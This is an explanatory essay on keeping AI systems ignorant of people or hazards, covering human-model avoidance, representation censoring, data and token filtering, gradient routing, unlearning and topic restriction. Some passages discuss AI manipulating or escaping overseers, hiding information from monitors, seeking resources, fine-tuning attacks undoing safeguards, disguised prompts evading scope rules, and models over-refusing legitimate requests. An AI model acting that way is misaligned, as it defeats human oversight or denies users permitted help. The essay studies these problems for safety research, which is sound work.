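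Even when a system has no human model, its engineers adjust it and try again each time they reject a flawed plan, and over many rounds they may select a system whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people revise the system, while a system with a human model can tailor every plan to its judges.

The same knowledge would help a system that was trying to escape control. Knowing which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook would help it hide what it is doing or get into a secure computer. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building the system could turn modelling into manipulation.

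Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. A programmer who gets a plus or minus sign wrong could make a system pursue the opposite of its intended goal without limit. The result might be bad if the goal concerned abstract puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences would seek out whatever people most want to avoid. Outsiders could also try to influence a system that cares about people's welfare by threatening to harm people. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that the worst outcomes depend on information about people. This is plausible as a claim about how bad the worst failures are, but an AI that pursued puzzles without limit could still do enormous damage by taking resources that people need.

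### What could such a system do?

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system without human models would be hard to put to use. Even if it could prove any theorem or manufacture objects atom by atom, somebody would still have to work out how to use those abilities to improve people's lives, without help from an AI that understands what people want.

Part of the difficulty is stating the task. If engineers write down an exact objective for the transit system, they will leave out things they care about. An instruction to minimise average travel time might produce stations that nobody in a wheelchair can enter. Designers usually deal with such gaps by having the system infer what people meant, which requires a model of people. The task itself also contains information about people, because a transit system is designed for them, and even an abstract puzzle contains clues about whoever made it.

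Systems that model people may also perform better. In *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019), CHAI, a research centre on human-compatible AI, describes an experiment with a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players coordinate in a shared kitchen. Shah and Carroll asked whether an AI that had practised only against itself could cooperate with people. They found that modelling people was important, and that even a naive model led to significant improvements. The result is expected for cooperative work, but it has little bearing on a system that only predicts how proteins fold.

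Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether to use human models, because the choice affects the whole design. An AI that learns in a computer-generated world is much less likely to form human models than one that learns from human writing and video. Language models learn from human writing. If developers removed a list of poisons from what the clinic's assistant knows, it could still know a great deal about patients, including how to reassure or frighten them.

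### Oversight also teaches the system about people

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, by then at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah first argued that what a system learns about people depends mainly on its task. An AI for physics would learn little about them and an AI for marketing would learn a lot, whatever the training method.

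Garrabrant replied that it also depends on what the trainers judge. If they judge only results, such as whether a design works in a physics simulation, their feedback may contain little information about people. If they also judge how the system reasoned, their feedback reveals how people think, and the system can learn from that. Shah agreed, and guessed that such feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten (a number he admitted he made up) but add only about 1% in a marketing system.

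People may be unable to supervise an AI system's reasoning without teaching it about themselves. Garrabrant raised this as a risk of human oversight. In a later summary, Shah presented it as the main argument against avoiding human models, because keeping the system ignorant of people would then mean giving up supervision that could greatly improve safety.

This makes the case for ignorance a choice between two risks. A system that people supervise closely may learn to manipulate them, while one that learns to reason on its own may develop dangerous habits that nobody notices. Garrabrant agreed the risks were different in kind but wasn't sure which was greater. Neither approach satisfied him, so he wanted researchers to explore both. Shah thought close supervision was more than a hundred times as likely to lead to a workable plan.

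The choice is less stark when software can check the result, as with a mathematical proof. Kumar and Garrabrant had similarly suggested replacing human feedback with an algorithm where possible. But checking a proof doesn't show what else the system was thinking about while it found the proof.

By 2021 Garrabrant also had a new reason for avoiding human models. He thought researchers might one day be able to look inside a system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people, but he had no hope that they could tell honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on only the manipulative kind. Shah was more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that manipulation is harder to spot when the legitimate task resembles it.

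### Connected facts

Even if ignorance of a subject would be safer, it may be hard to achieve. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) imagined an AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. Ideally the exclusion would be "reflectively stable", meaning that an AI able to change itself would not want to remove it. At the time, nobody had investigated how to build such an AI.

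Yudkowsky asked how an AI could predict everything very well except what is in a particular basement. The basement affects things outside it. A freezer there adds to the electricity bill, and a leak brings a plumber. To predict the bill and the plumber, the AI needs some internal quantity that varies with what is in the basement. If its makers forbid it to model the basement but still reward accuracy about everything else, it will probably build something that serves the same purpose in another form.

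His other example is an AI that is a brilliant mathematician but never knows or cares whether 333 is prime. Any number whose digits add up to a multiple of nine is divisible by nine, and the digits of 333 add up to 9, so 333 isn't prime. The AI's makers could stop it from using this rule whenever it sees 333. But if somebody then asked it to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1), the answer would be 333, and the question itself would show that 333 is divisible by 3. Each further patch would take away another piece of ordinary arithmetic.

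A language model could in principle infer a missing fact from other facts it read in different places. *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, outlines a way to test this by training a model on related facts in separate documents and then asking it a question that requires combining them. The speaker said that models can do simple forms of this reasoning, but that it was to some extent an open question how well they handle harder forms.

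Yudkowsky pointed out that designers usually have a practical reason for excluding a subject, and that some degree of ignorance will be enough. They may not need the AI to know nothing about the subject, or to be as accurate as possible about everything else. A system might work out that people need to eat and still have no idea how to flatter a particular engineer. The clinic's assistant would be ignorant enough about poisons if it could infer that a substance is toxic but couldn't explain how to make it. Designers would then be aiming for a level of knowledge that experiments can measure.

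### Erasing what lies outside the domain

*Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a proposal that came out of a MIRI workshop, tries to make a system ignorant of everything outside its task. It relies on the fact that a neural network turns its input into long lists of internal numbers, called representations, before producing an output. If those numbers contain no information about a subject, the later parts of the network can't use any. The proposal would work as follows:

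1. Developers train the main network on its task, for example playing text-based adventure games.
2. They train another network, the adversary, to extract forbidden information from the main network's representations. For the games, this could mean predicting what people will say in a conversation.
3. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its errors. When the adversary's error signal reaches the main network, the developers reverse its sign, so that the main network changes in whatever way makes the adversary worse.
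4. They erase only the information that goes beyond what a simple model, already known to be safe, has about the forbidden subject. Without this allowance, the main network might lose too much to do its job.

One way to write the main network's objective is to minimise

*L*(task) + *λ* × max(0, *L*(baseline) − *L*(adversary))

where each *L* is an error and *λ* sets the weight of the censorship. If the adversary makes larger errors than the safe baseline, the penalty is zero. The penalty appears only when the representations reveal more about the forbidden subject than the baseline contains.

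In the proposal's two other examples, a social network could tune its news feed without the system learning more psychology than a simple model has, and an AI could do chemistry inside a sealed box while learning almost nothing about the world outside, including its own hardware.

The method comes from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015), which had more modest aims, such as preventing a decision from favouring a particular group or removing identifying information from data. There, the developer knows exactly which variable to hide. "Everything outside chemistry" is not such a variable, and a commenter on the MIRI proposal objected that the adversary needs a precise definition of what is forbidden. Otherwise, training will find the best solution that this adversary doesn't detect. In effect, the adversary enforces a list of harms inside the model, with the same gaps as any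 other such list.

Another commenter suggested applying default deny to knowledge, by censoring everything the system knows except what is relevant to the permitted domain. The developer would define that domain with examples, and it is hard to tell in advance whether they make it too broad or too narrow. The commenter proposed a test with a system that learns to translate between languages A and B and between B and C. Such systems can often translate between A and C without further training, so researchers could check whether censoring prevents this. That would test Yudkowsky's worry directly, since the forbidden skill combines two permitted ones.

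A network can also hide information instead of losing it. In *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*, Saunders describes a small version of this problem. An overseer sees the censored data, along with the correct answers for half of it, and tries to predict the other half of the answers. The system is rewarded more the worse the overseer does. Hiding information is harder in this test because the overseer can use the answers it has to learn how the system encodes the information. But a better overseer may still find information that this one misses.

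Erasing a concept often damages useful information too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) presents SPLICE, a method meant to limit this damage. SPLICE removes a concept by projecting the representations, which flattens them along chosen directions. It tilts the projection so that the representations keep exactly the same covariance with the quantity the model is meant to predict. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together in a straight-line relationship. The removal is also linear, so a more complex relationship with the erased concept could survive.

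*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* applies a related idea to language models. Training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers found the directions inside the model that corresponded to this wider misbehaviour and blocked them during training. The model still learned to write insecure code, but it did not become generally misaligned. This is encouraging, but the researchers had a specific concept to look for, while the MIRI proposal would have to remove subjects that nobody has named.

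### An AI that knows only science

Developers could avoid much of this erasing by never teaching the system about people. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has described a design called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that reveal a model's inner workings to make sure it thinks about nothing else. The system could be very valuable if it solved problems in medicine or materials, and it would find it harder to trick people because it would know so little about them.

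Hubinger argues that a system that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build another system that thinks about forbidden ones. Developers would therefore also have to prevent the first system from pursuing goals of its own, or make sure that it optimizes only for the immediate step. Hubinger hopes that this would be easier if the system had no models of humans, since thinking about people, who have goals, may make a system more likely to form its own.

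A STEM AI also can't help work out how to make later systems share human aims, one of the most important uses of advanced AI, because that work requires thinking about people. It might even make the world more dangerous by speeding up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without matching progress in safety.

Shah thought a STEM AI would be less risky than a closely supervised system if it was only somewhat more capable than people, but much more frightening if it was far more capable. A very capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources. That would give it a reason to study the world, including the people in it, and it could learn about them quickly. Its initial ignorance would have protected people only briefly, and its makers would have missed the chance to teach it to do what they want.

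### When ignorance is the danger

A system might also need the forbidden knowledge to protect itself. *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* makes this argument about a very speculative threat. Some researchers worry that an AI could reason in detail about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe and be influenced by the threats or offers it imagines them making, without receiving any message. Yudkowsky had suggested preventing early systems from thinking about such beings at all.

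The essay describes a well-meaning AI that notices a strange mental block whenever it approaches a certain subject. Its makers probably put the block there to protect it, but a hostile intelligence posing as them could have done so. The AI feels obliged to find out, so it removes the block and then has to face the threat with whatever defences it has. The essay argues for giving the AI good defences from the start, though its author has "no idea how to do this" and admits that a single story leaves room for many objections. The story also assumes an AI that can inspect and rewrite itself. The problem is less serious for a model that never learned the subject, because it has no block to discover, though it may have a gap in its knowledge.

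The more ordinary danger is that an AI's ignorance harms other people. *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, gives the example of an AI that knows it must not commit murder but doesn't know that arsenic kills, so it sells food containing arsenic and people die. According to the post, this problem should solve itself, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous will probably understand such things. That is reasonable if the AI is ignorant because it lacks ability, but less reassuring if developers deliberately removed the knowledge and took care to stop the AI from rebuilding it.

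For the clinic, a lot depends on which facts the developer removes. An assistant that doesn't know how to make a poison can still warn a patient who describes the symptoms of poisoning. If the developer removed all toxicology, the assistant might tell that patient to rest and drink water. The clinic could keep the missing knowledge in a separate checker that reads the conversation and alerts a nurse but never writes to patients. The checker would have to catch every case that the assistant can no longer recognize.

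## Can knowledge be kept out of a model?

A clinic that wants an assistant with no knowledge of toxicology would need a developer who can produce one. The developer could delete the relevant text before training, steer what the model learns from that text into one part of the network and then delete that part, or train the model on everything and then try to make it forget the toxicology. The last method is the weakest in published experiments. Nearly all of these experiments used small models and fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

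### Filtering documents

Data filtering acts before the model is trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it at an unusually large scale for public research. The team came mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. An output filter gives these models little protection because whoever runs the model can switch it off.

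They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 550 billion tokens of text. The target was "proxy" knowledge about biological weapons, meaning facts about virology and laboratory methods that are harmless in themselves but related to what a weapon-maker would need. The full filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". A language model compiled the list from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to raise suspicion, and go straight through.
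2. A small classifier reads the rest and discards any document that it scores above a threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training did. A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip it and discard everything the blocklist catches. O'Brien and colleagues did this for the main body of training text, removing 8.42% of the documents. They compared the filter with and without the classifier only on a smaller batch of higher-quality text used at the end of training. The blocklist alone removed 9.36% of those documents, and adding the classifier reduced that to 4.96%.

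A model can score well above chance on the standard test of this knowledge without having the knowledge. Each question has four options, so guessing at random scores about 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they hid the options and checked to which answer the model assigned the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models protected by circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text.

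The team saw no decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. But they stopped training once their models reached about 50% on the original weapons test, and the models were weaker than others of their size. A stronger model might show a decline.

Filtering's main advantage was its resistance when the team attacked the models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which a business might do to adapt a model, quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

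This is a big improvement, but 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, and note that the proxy documents and test questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Nobody has measured how much text a determined attacker would need.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than habits. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive, whereas a particular fact about a virus appears in only a few documents. If they are right, a developer could filter out the recipe for a toxin but not a tendency to frighten patients.

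The team also tried replacing the missing facts with false ones by having a language model rewrite the biology documents incorrectly. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the forbidden subject. The team suspects that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the topic to guess well.

### Filtering single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text. An article about a water-saving farm may mention *E. coli* in one sentence, so the filter must either discard the article or let the sentence through. Such sentences matter because models learn from small fragments of text. In 2019, the makers of the language model GPT-2 found that it had learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

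Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to produce models that knew biology but no medicine, because models they could afford to train would have been too weak to show a dangerous ability. Their method works as follows:

1. A tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features picks out those that respond to medical text. Tokens that strongly activate several of these features get the label "medical", and so do neighbouring tokens that activate at least one.
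2. A smaller classifier learns from these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a word, since "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing.
3. During training, a placeholder replaces each medical token, and the model never practises predicting what was there. In a milder version the model still sees the token but does not practise predicting it.

The researchers removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, depending on the run. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

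They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changes with size. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing *C* predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a smaller amount *C*′. The slowdown is

*C* / *C*′

For the largest model, document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times, and token removal caused one of over 7,000 times. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

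The second figure, a 7,000-fold slowdown, can reflect only a modest difference in prediction error, because a model's error falls slowly as computing grows. For example, if error were inversely proportional to the 0.05th power of computing, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean an error about 56% higher. The researchers' models also spanned only about a 100-fold range of computing, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any they trained.

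The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Their scores fell slightly in biology, but not noticeably in other sciences or the humanities. They still answered everyday health questions, though the token-filtered models were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one. One response described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", and another listed dry lips as a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease.

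A model like this needs to learn to decline questions about the subject it hasn't studied, and Rathi and Radford found that it can. After some training in refusal, models trained with medical tokens removed declined health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

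Their explanation is that the token-filtered model learns to separate words it has practised from words it hasn't. But the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to teach them to treat two removed subjects differently.

Filtering depends heavily on the quality of the labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and adding errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding more text, but the model then learns somewhat less about everything else. Rathi and Radford found that this affects larger models less because they need fewer examples to learn what remains. They warn that the same ability could reverse the trend in very capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses.

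### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Every filter misses some of the text it targets, and a strict one also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from "Deep Ignorance" catches 98% of its target text, but only 44% of what it flags is target text. An alternative is to train the model on all the text and control where in the network it stores the unwanted knowledge.

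Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by selectively blocking the error signal that adjusts a network's weights during training, so that chosen text changed only chosen weights. For removing knowledge they used three steps:

1. Expand: add spare neurons to some layers of the network.
2. Route: train the network on all the text, but on unwanted text let the spare neurons do most or all of the learning in those layers.
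3. Ablate: delete the spare neurons, then train briefly on acceptable text to repair the damage.

Their first test used a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. They wanted the model to forget the stories that mentioned forests or trees. When they had labelled only some of those stories, the method beat every alternative they tried, including filtering out the labelled ones.

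The reason is an effect they call absorption, in which related knowledge gathers in the same place in a model. In another experiment, they routed learning about the single word "California" to one position in a model's internal numbers. Afterwards, words such as "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Colorado" were also strongly associated with that position, although nobody had routed them there. When data is only filtered, the whole network learns about forests from an unlabelled forest story. A routed network already has neurons that are good at forests, so much of what it learns from the story ends up in them and is removed along with them.

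Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed this into a method called Selective Gradient Masking. They reserve part of every layer for the unwanted subject and sort the training text into three groups. Text that clearly belongs to the subject can change only the reserved part. They switch that part off for some of the clearly acceptable text, so the model learns to work without it. Uncertain text trains the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

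They first tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with about 3% of each layer reserved for Spanish. When some of the Spanish was unlabelled, their method removed more Spanish than filtering did, but the resulting model was also worse at English. The share of unlabelled Spanish that leaked into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

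In a more realistic test, they removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The narrow filter dropped articles about biology, and the broad filter also dropped articles about medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than either filtered model. It needed about 6% more computation than an ordinarily trained model to reach the same general knowledge.

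They also measured how much biology text each model needed in further training to match the biology knowledge of an unrestricted model. The new method and the broad filter both needed 92 million tokens, and the narrow filter needed 85 million. So confinement was no harder to reverse than broad filtering, and its advantage is that it keeps more of the neighbouring knowledge. That would matter to a clinic's developer, because toxicology overlaps so much with ordinary pharmacology. But "Deep Ignorance" used models about 27 times larger than theirs, and the measurements of leakage stop at 64 million parameters, so it would be risky to assume that the trend continues up to commercial models.

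### Unlearning

Filtering and confinement both require training a model from the beginning, which few organisations can afford. Developers can apply unlearning to a model that has already been trained.

A common method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. The developer collects a "forget set" of unwanted text and a "retain set" of ordinary text, then adjusts the weights to minimise

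‖*h*(*x*) − *c* · *u*‖² + *γ* ‖*h*(*z*) − *h*₀(*z*)‖²

averaged over texts *x* from the forget set and *z* from the retain set. Here *h* is the list of internal numbers that one layer of the model produces, *h*₀ is what the original model produced there, *u* is a random list, and *c* and *γ* are settings. The first term replaces the model's representation of unwanted text with noise. The second keeps everything else as it was.

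The noise hides the knowledge more than it destroys it. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia test, a model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge after 13 million tokens, about a seventh of the number needed with their own method. In Rathi and Radford's medical test, RMU left their largest model worse at medicine than the filtered models, but it recovered with a thirteenth of the text needed by the model trained without medical tokens. Its error dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, which suggests that it was regaining access to old knowledge more than relearning the subject.

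A patient who types questions into a clinic's website can't fine-tune the assistant, so this weakness matters most for models that people can download or steal. But unlearning can also fail without any change to the weights.

One way is through related facts. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it still knows that Mount Fuji has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, anyone can put the two together. This is the practical form of Yudkowsky's problem with the basement. Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts that each of two models knew, applied several unlearning methods, and then collected related facts that the model still believed, up to three steps away. A second language model scored from 0 to 5 how easily it could infer the missing fact from these. They measured success as

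(score before − score after) / score before

and averaged it over the facts.

Counting related facts reduced measured effectiveness by at least 20% in most cases, and by over 30% in more than half. Some of these percentages are less impressive than they look, because many of the methods had achieved very little to begin with. The inferences were also made by a stronger model that was given all the clues, so the weaker model might not have made them. Some were guesses. For example, one model no longer identified a firm of architects as the creator of a building in Toronto, but it still associated the firm with a property company and identified that company as the building's owner. Those links make the answer likely but don't prove it.

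Removing the related facts as well can also change the model's answers to neighbouring questions, which should stay the same. On one of the two models, the method that did best by this stricter measure changed more than 80% of those answers.

Models can also reveal knowledge in the chain of reasoning that many newer ones write out before they answer. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, applied RMU to two such models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on questions about hazardous subjects. Both models' final answers fell to about 31% correct, not far above the 25% they would get by guessing. But the smaller model still added relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option or pointed to the right one in 19.7% of its chains of reasoning, and the larger model did so in 31.2%. Telling the models to skip the reasoning, or penalising words such as "wait"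 that usually appear in it, barely helped.

RMU also damaged the larger model's reasoning on other subjects. Its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 94% to 73%. To fix this, Wang and colleagues added noise to the reasoning about forbidden subjects as well, and used worked mathematics problems to preserve reasoning in general. Leaks fell to about 1% in the smaller model and to zero in the larger, and most of the mathematical ability survived. Without the mathematics problems, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests. Wang and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would bring the knowledge back, but the evidence from plain RMU suggests it may well.

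### Working out what is missing

Even perfect removal of knowledge would not help if the model could rediscover it. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 classic computer science procedures, such as Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network.

For each algorithm, they trained a model to stop revealing it by rewarding readable answers that disclosed nothing about it. They then set a programming problem that required that algorithm or a variant. The model could run code, submit a solution and, if it failed, get a critique from a copy of itself before trying again. A solution counted only if it passed every test within a time limit that ruled out slower methods. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm without hints, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a step-by-step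 explanation in words.

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, no hint | After unlearning, general hint | After unlearning, step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.0% | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

These are average success rates over the 20 algorithms. For nine of them, including most of the harder ones, no model ever succeeded without hints. The critiques kept a model from giving up early and raised its success rate, but did not help it recover any additional algorithm.

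Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates after unlearning as a rough upper limit on the models' ability to reinvent algorithms, since some successes may come from leftover memory. Their results support this. Gemma solved the Dijkstra problems more often after unlearning (88%) than before (52%), and Dijkstra's was the algorithm it had forgotten least. But unlearning can also make a model less capable, which would lower the rates. After Gemma lost one text-compression algorithm, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 46%, so its failure to reinvent that algorithm may be partly due to this general decline.

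The effect of hints is the most relevant result for anyone who relies on a model not knowing something. One of the nine algorithms finds the majority item in a list in a single pass. Qwen3-4B-Thinking never rediscovered it in 128 attempts, but succeeded every time when it was given the explanation. Someone who already has a good description of a method can restore it to the model with a paragraph of text.

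The unlearning tests used models of at most 12 billion parameters, which are much weaker at mathematics and programming than the leading models of late 2026, so the nine failures are poor evidence about what a leading model would do. Zhao and colleagues also ran a simpler test that included two larger models, of 27 and 31 billion parameters. They left the weights unchanged and stopped the models from writing the algorithms' names. The larger models' success rates fell from 94% to 76% and from 99% to 78%, so even these models relied on remembered names. Both still solved problems for all 20 algorithms at least some of the time, while each of the two smaller models in the test failed completely on some. Because the larger models still had the algorithms in their weights, the results are better evidence about recall than about invention.

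Filtering training data should work better for facts that come from the laboratory than for methods a clever programmer could derive. A model can work out an algorithm by thinking and check it by running code, but it needs measurements to deduce which mutations let a virus spread through the air or what dose of a drug damages the liver. Nobody seems to have tested this on a leading model trained without the knowledge.

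### What the model reads during use

All of these methods act on the weights, but a system's knowledge scope also includes whatever it reads while working. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions written from the summaries of biology papers, asking each question with and without the summary attached. With the summary, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breaking mostly still failed to answer, because that method interferes with how a model processes the subject wherever the text comes from. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore work well together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document.

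The questions were deliberately easy enough for an untrained person to answer from the summary. The results show that a filtered model can look something up, but not that it can use a document as an expert would. A model with no training in the field may miss problems that an expert might notice, such as a paper's method not working with different equipment.

Suppose the developer has removed all toxicology from the clinic's assistant, and the clinic then connects it to a web search. If a patient asks how much of a garden plant would be fatal and the search returns a page with the answer, the assistant can repeat it. Limiting the search to the clinic's own leaflets prevents this, but the patient can still paste the page into the conversation and ask for an explanation. The assistant adds less in that case because the patient already has the information. O'Brien and colleagues make the same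 point about search in general, since a person can usually search without the model.

The clinic can also use this to its advantage by giving the assistant a pharmacist's leaflet on accidental poisoning. The assistant could then tell a worried parent whom to call, even though it learned nothing about poisons in training. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies running their own models could connect a database of sensitive knowledge only for users they trust. The clinic's pharmacists could then get answers about toxic doses from the same model that can't provide them to the public. Most clinics, though, will buy a general model that already knows the subject, and will have to keep it on topic by other means.

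## How can an assistant be held to its subject?

An operator can most easily keep a general model on topic by stating the topic in the system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The clinic could instruct its assistant to discuss only medicines and the clinic's services, and to politely decline everything else. If that isn't reliable enough, developers can train the model to decline off-topic requests, or add a classifier that screens requests before the model answers them.

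A clinic loses little beyond the cost of running the model if its assistant helps a patient with algebra homework, but other off-topic answers matter more. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant only to explain the software. If a user asks it to recommend a treatment, the answer could breach regulations or professional rules even if it is technically correct.

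### Written instructions

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, measured how well instructions work on their own. They gave 26 language models the system prompts of 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the job, listed what to answer and what to refuse, gave examples and included rules for resisting manipulation. The team then tested the assistants with:

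- 50 questions within each assistant's job, which GPT-5 wrote and three people checked
- 3,351 plain off-topic questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects
- disguised versions of the same off-topic questions, which another model had rewritten to look like part of the assistant's job. For a scheduling assistant, an algebra problem might become a puzzle about appointment times with the same solution.

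The table shows some of the results in English. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Legitimate questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
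| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Instructions were enough to hold Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two of the strongest models of the time, to their subject. Most of the others either answered disguised questions or refused legitimate ones. GPT-4o mini caught most of the disguised questions but also refused 35% of the legitimate ones. Mistral's model accepted 73% of legitimate questions in English but only 49% in Hindi. All of these models now have successors, but a clinic may well choose a small, cheap model, and the smallest ones tested did very badly.

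The acceptance rates are probably higher than they would be in practice, because the team kept only questions that all three checkers agreed were within the assistant's job, and patients also ask borderline ones. Lei and colleagues treat an answer to a harmless off-topic question as a sign that the model might also break more important rules. That is possible, but exam questions can't show it, because developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests.

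Once a model has answered one off-topic question, it is more likely to answer others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, the team started each conversation with a disguised off-topic question that the model had already failed to refuse. Llama 3.3's refusal rate then fell from 99.6% to 53% on plain off-topic questions and from 69% to 3% on disguised ones. Mistral's model still refused nearly all the plain questions, but its refusal rate on disguised ones fell from 93% to 29%.

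Reminding the model of its instructions can help. The team added a sentence after each question telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same sentence made one of Google's Gemma models refuse 63% of legitimate questions, up from 26%. The team also had models rewrite each question in its shortest form before answering, which removes some of the disguise. This raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions from 63% to 75%.

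A chatbot often has to apply several rules to one message. A patient might ask whether a drug is safe with alcohol and whether the pharmacy next door sells it for less. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) reports on 1,000 human-labelled cases from chatbots that organisations were already using with their own content rules. More than one rule applied in 47.6% of the cases, and the chatbots were about three times as likely to get those wrong. At that ratio, messages involving several rules would account for nearly three-quarters of all errors. The error rate was 33.1% in a controlled test that used 30 invented companies and included such messages.

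### Training a model to decline

*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared instructions with several kinds of training. In one experiment, the IBM team allowed a small Mistral model to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and judging whether a film review is positive. They trained it to decline maths problems and requests to work out what a program does. They then tested it on those tasks and on kinds of off-topic request not used in training.

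| Method | Allowed requests refused | Off-topic requests refused, kinds used in training | Off-topic requests refused, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on example refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breaking | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal numbers | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Fine-tuning trains the model to give a fixed refusal to off-topic requests. Preference training shows it a good and a bad reply to each request. Circuit breaking scrambles the model's processing of off-topic requests. O'Brien and colleagues used the same method against dangerous biology.

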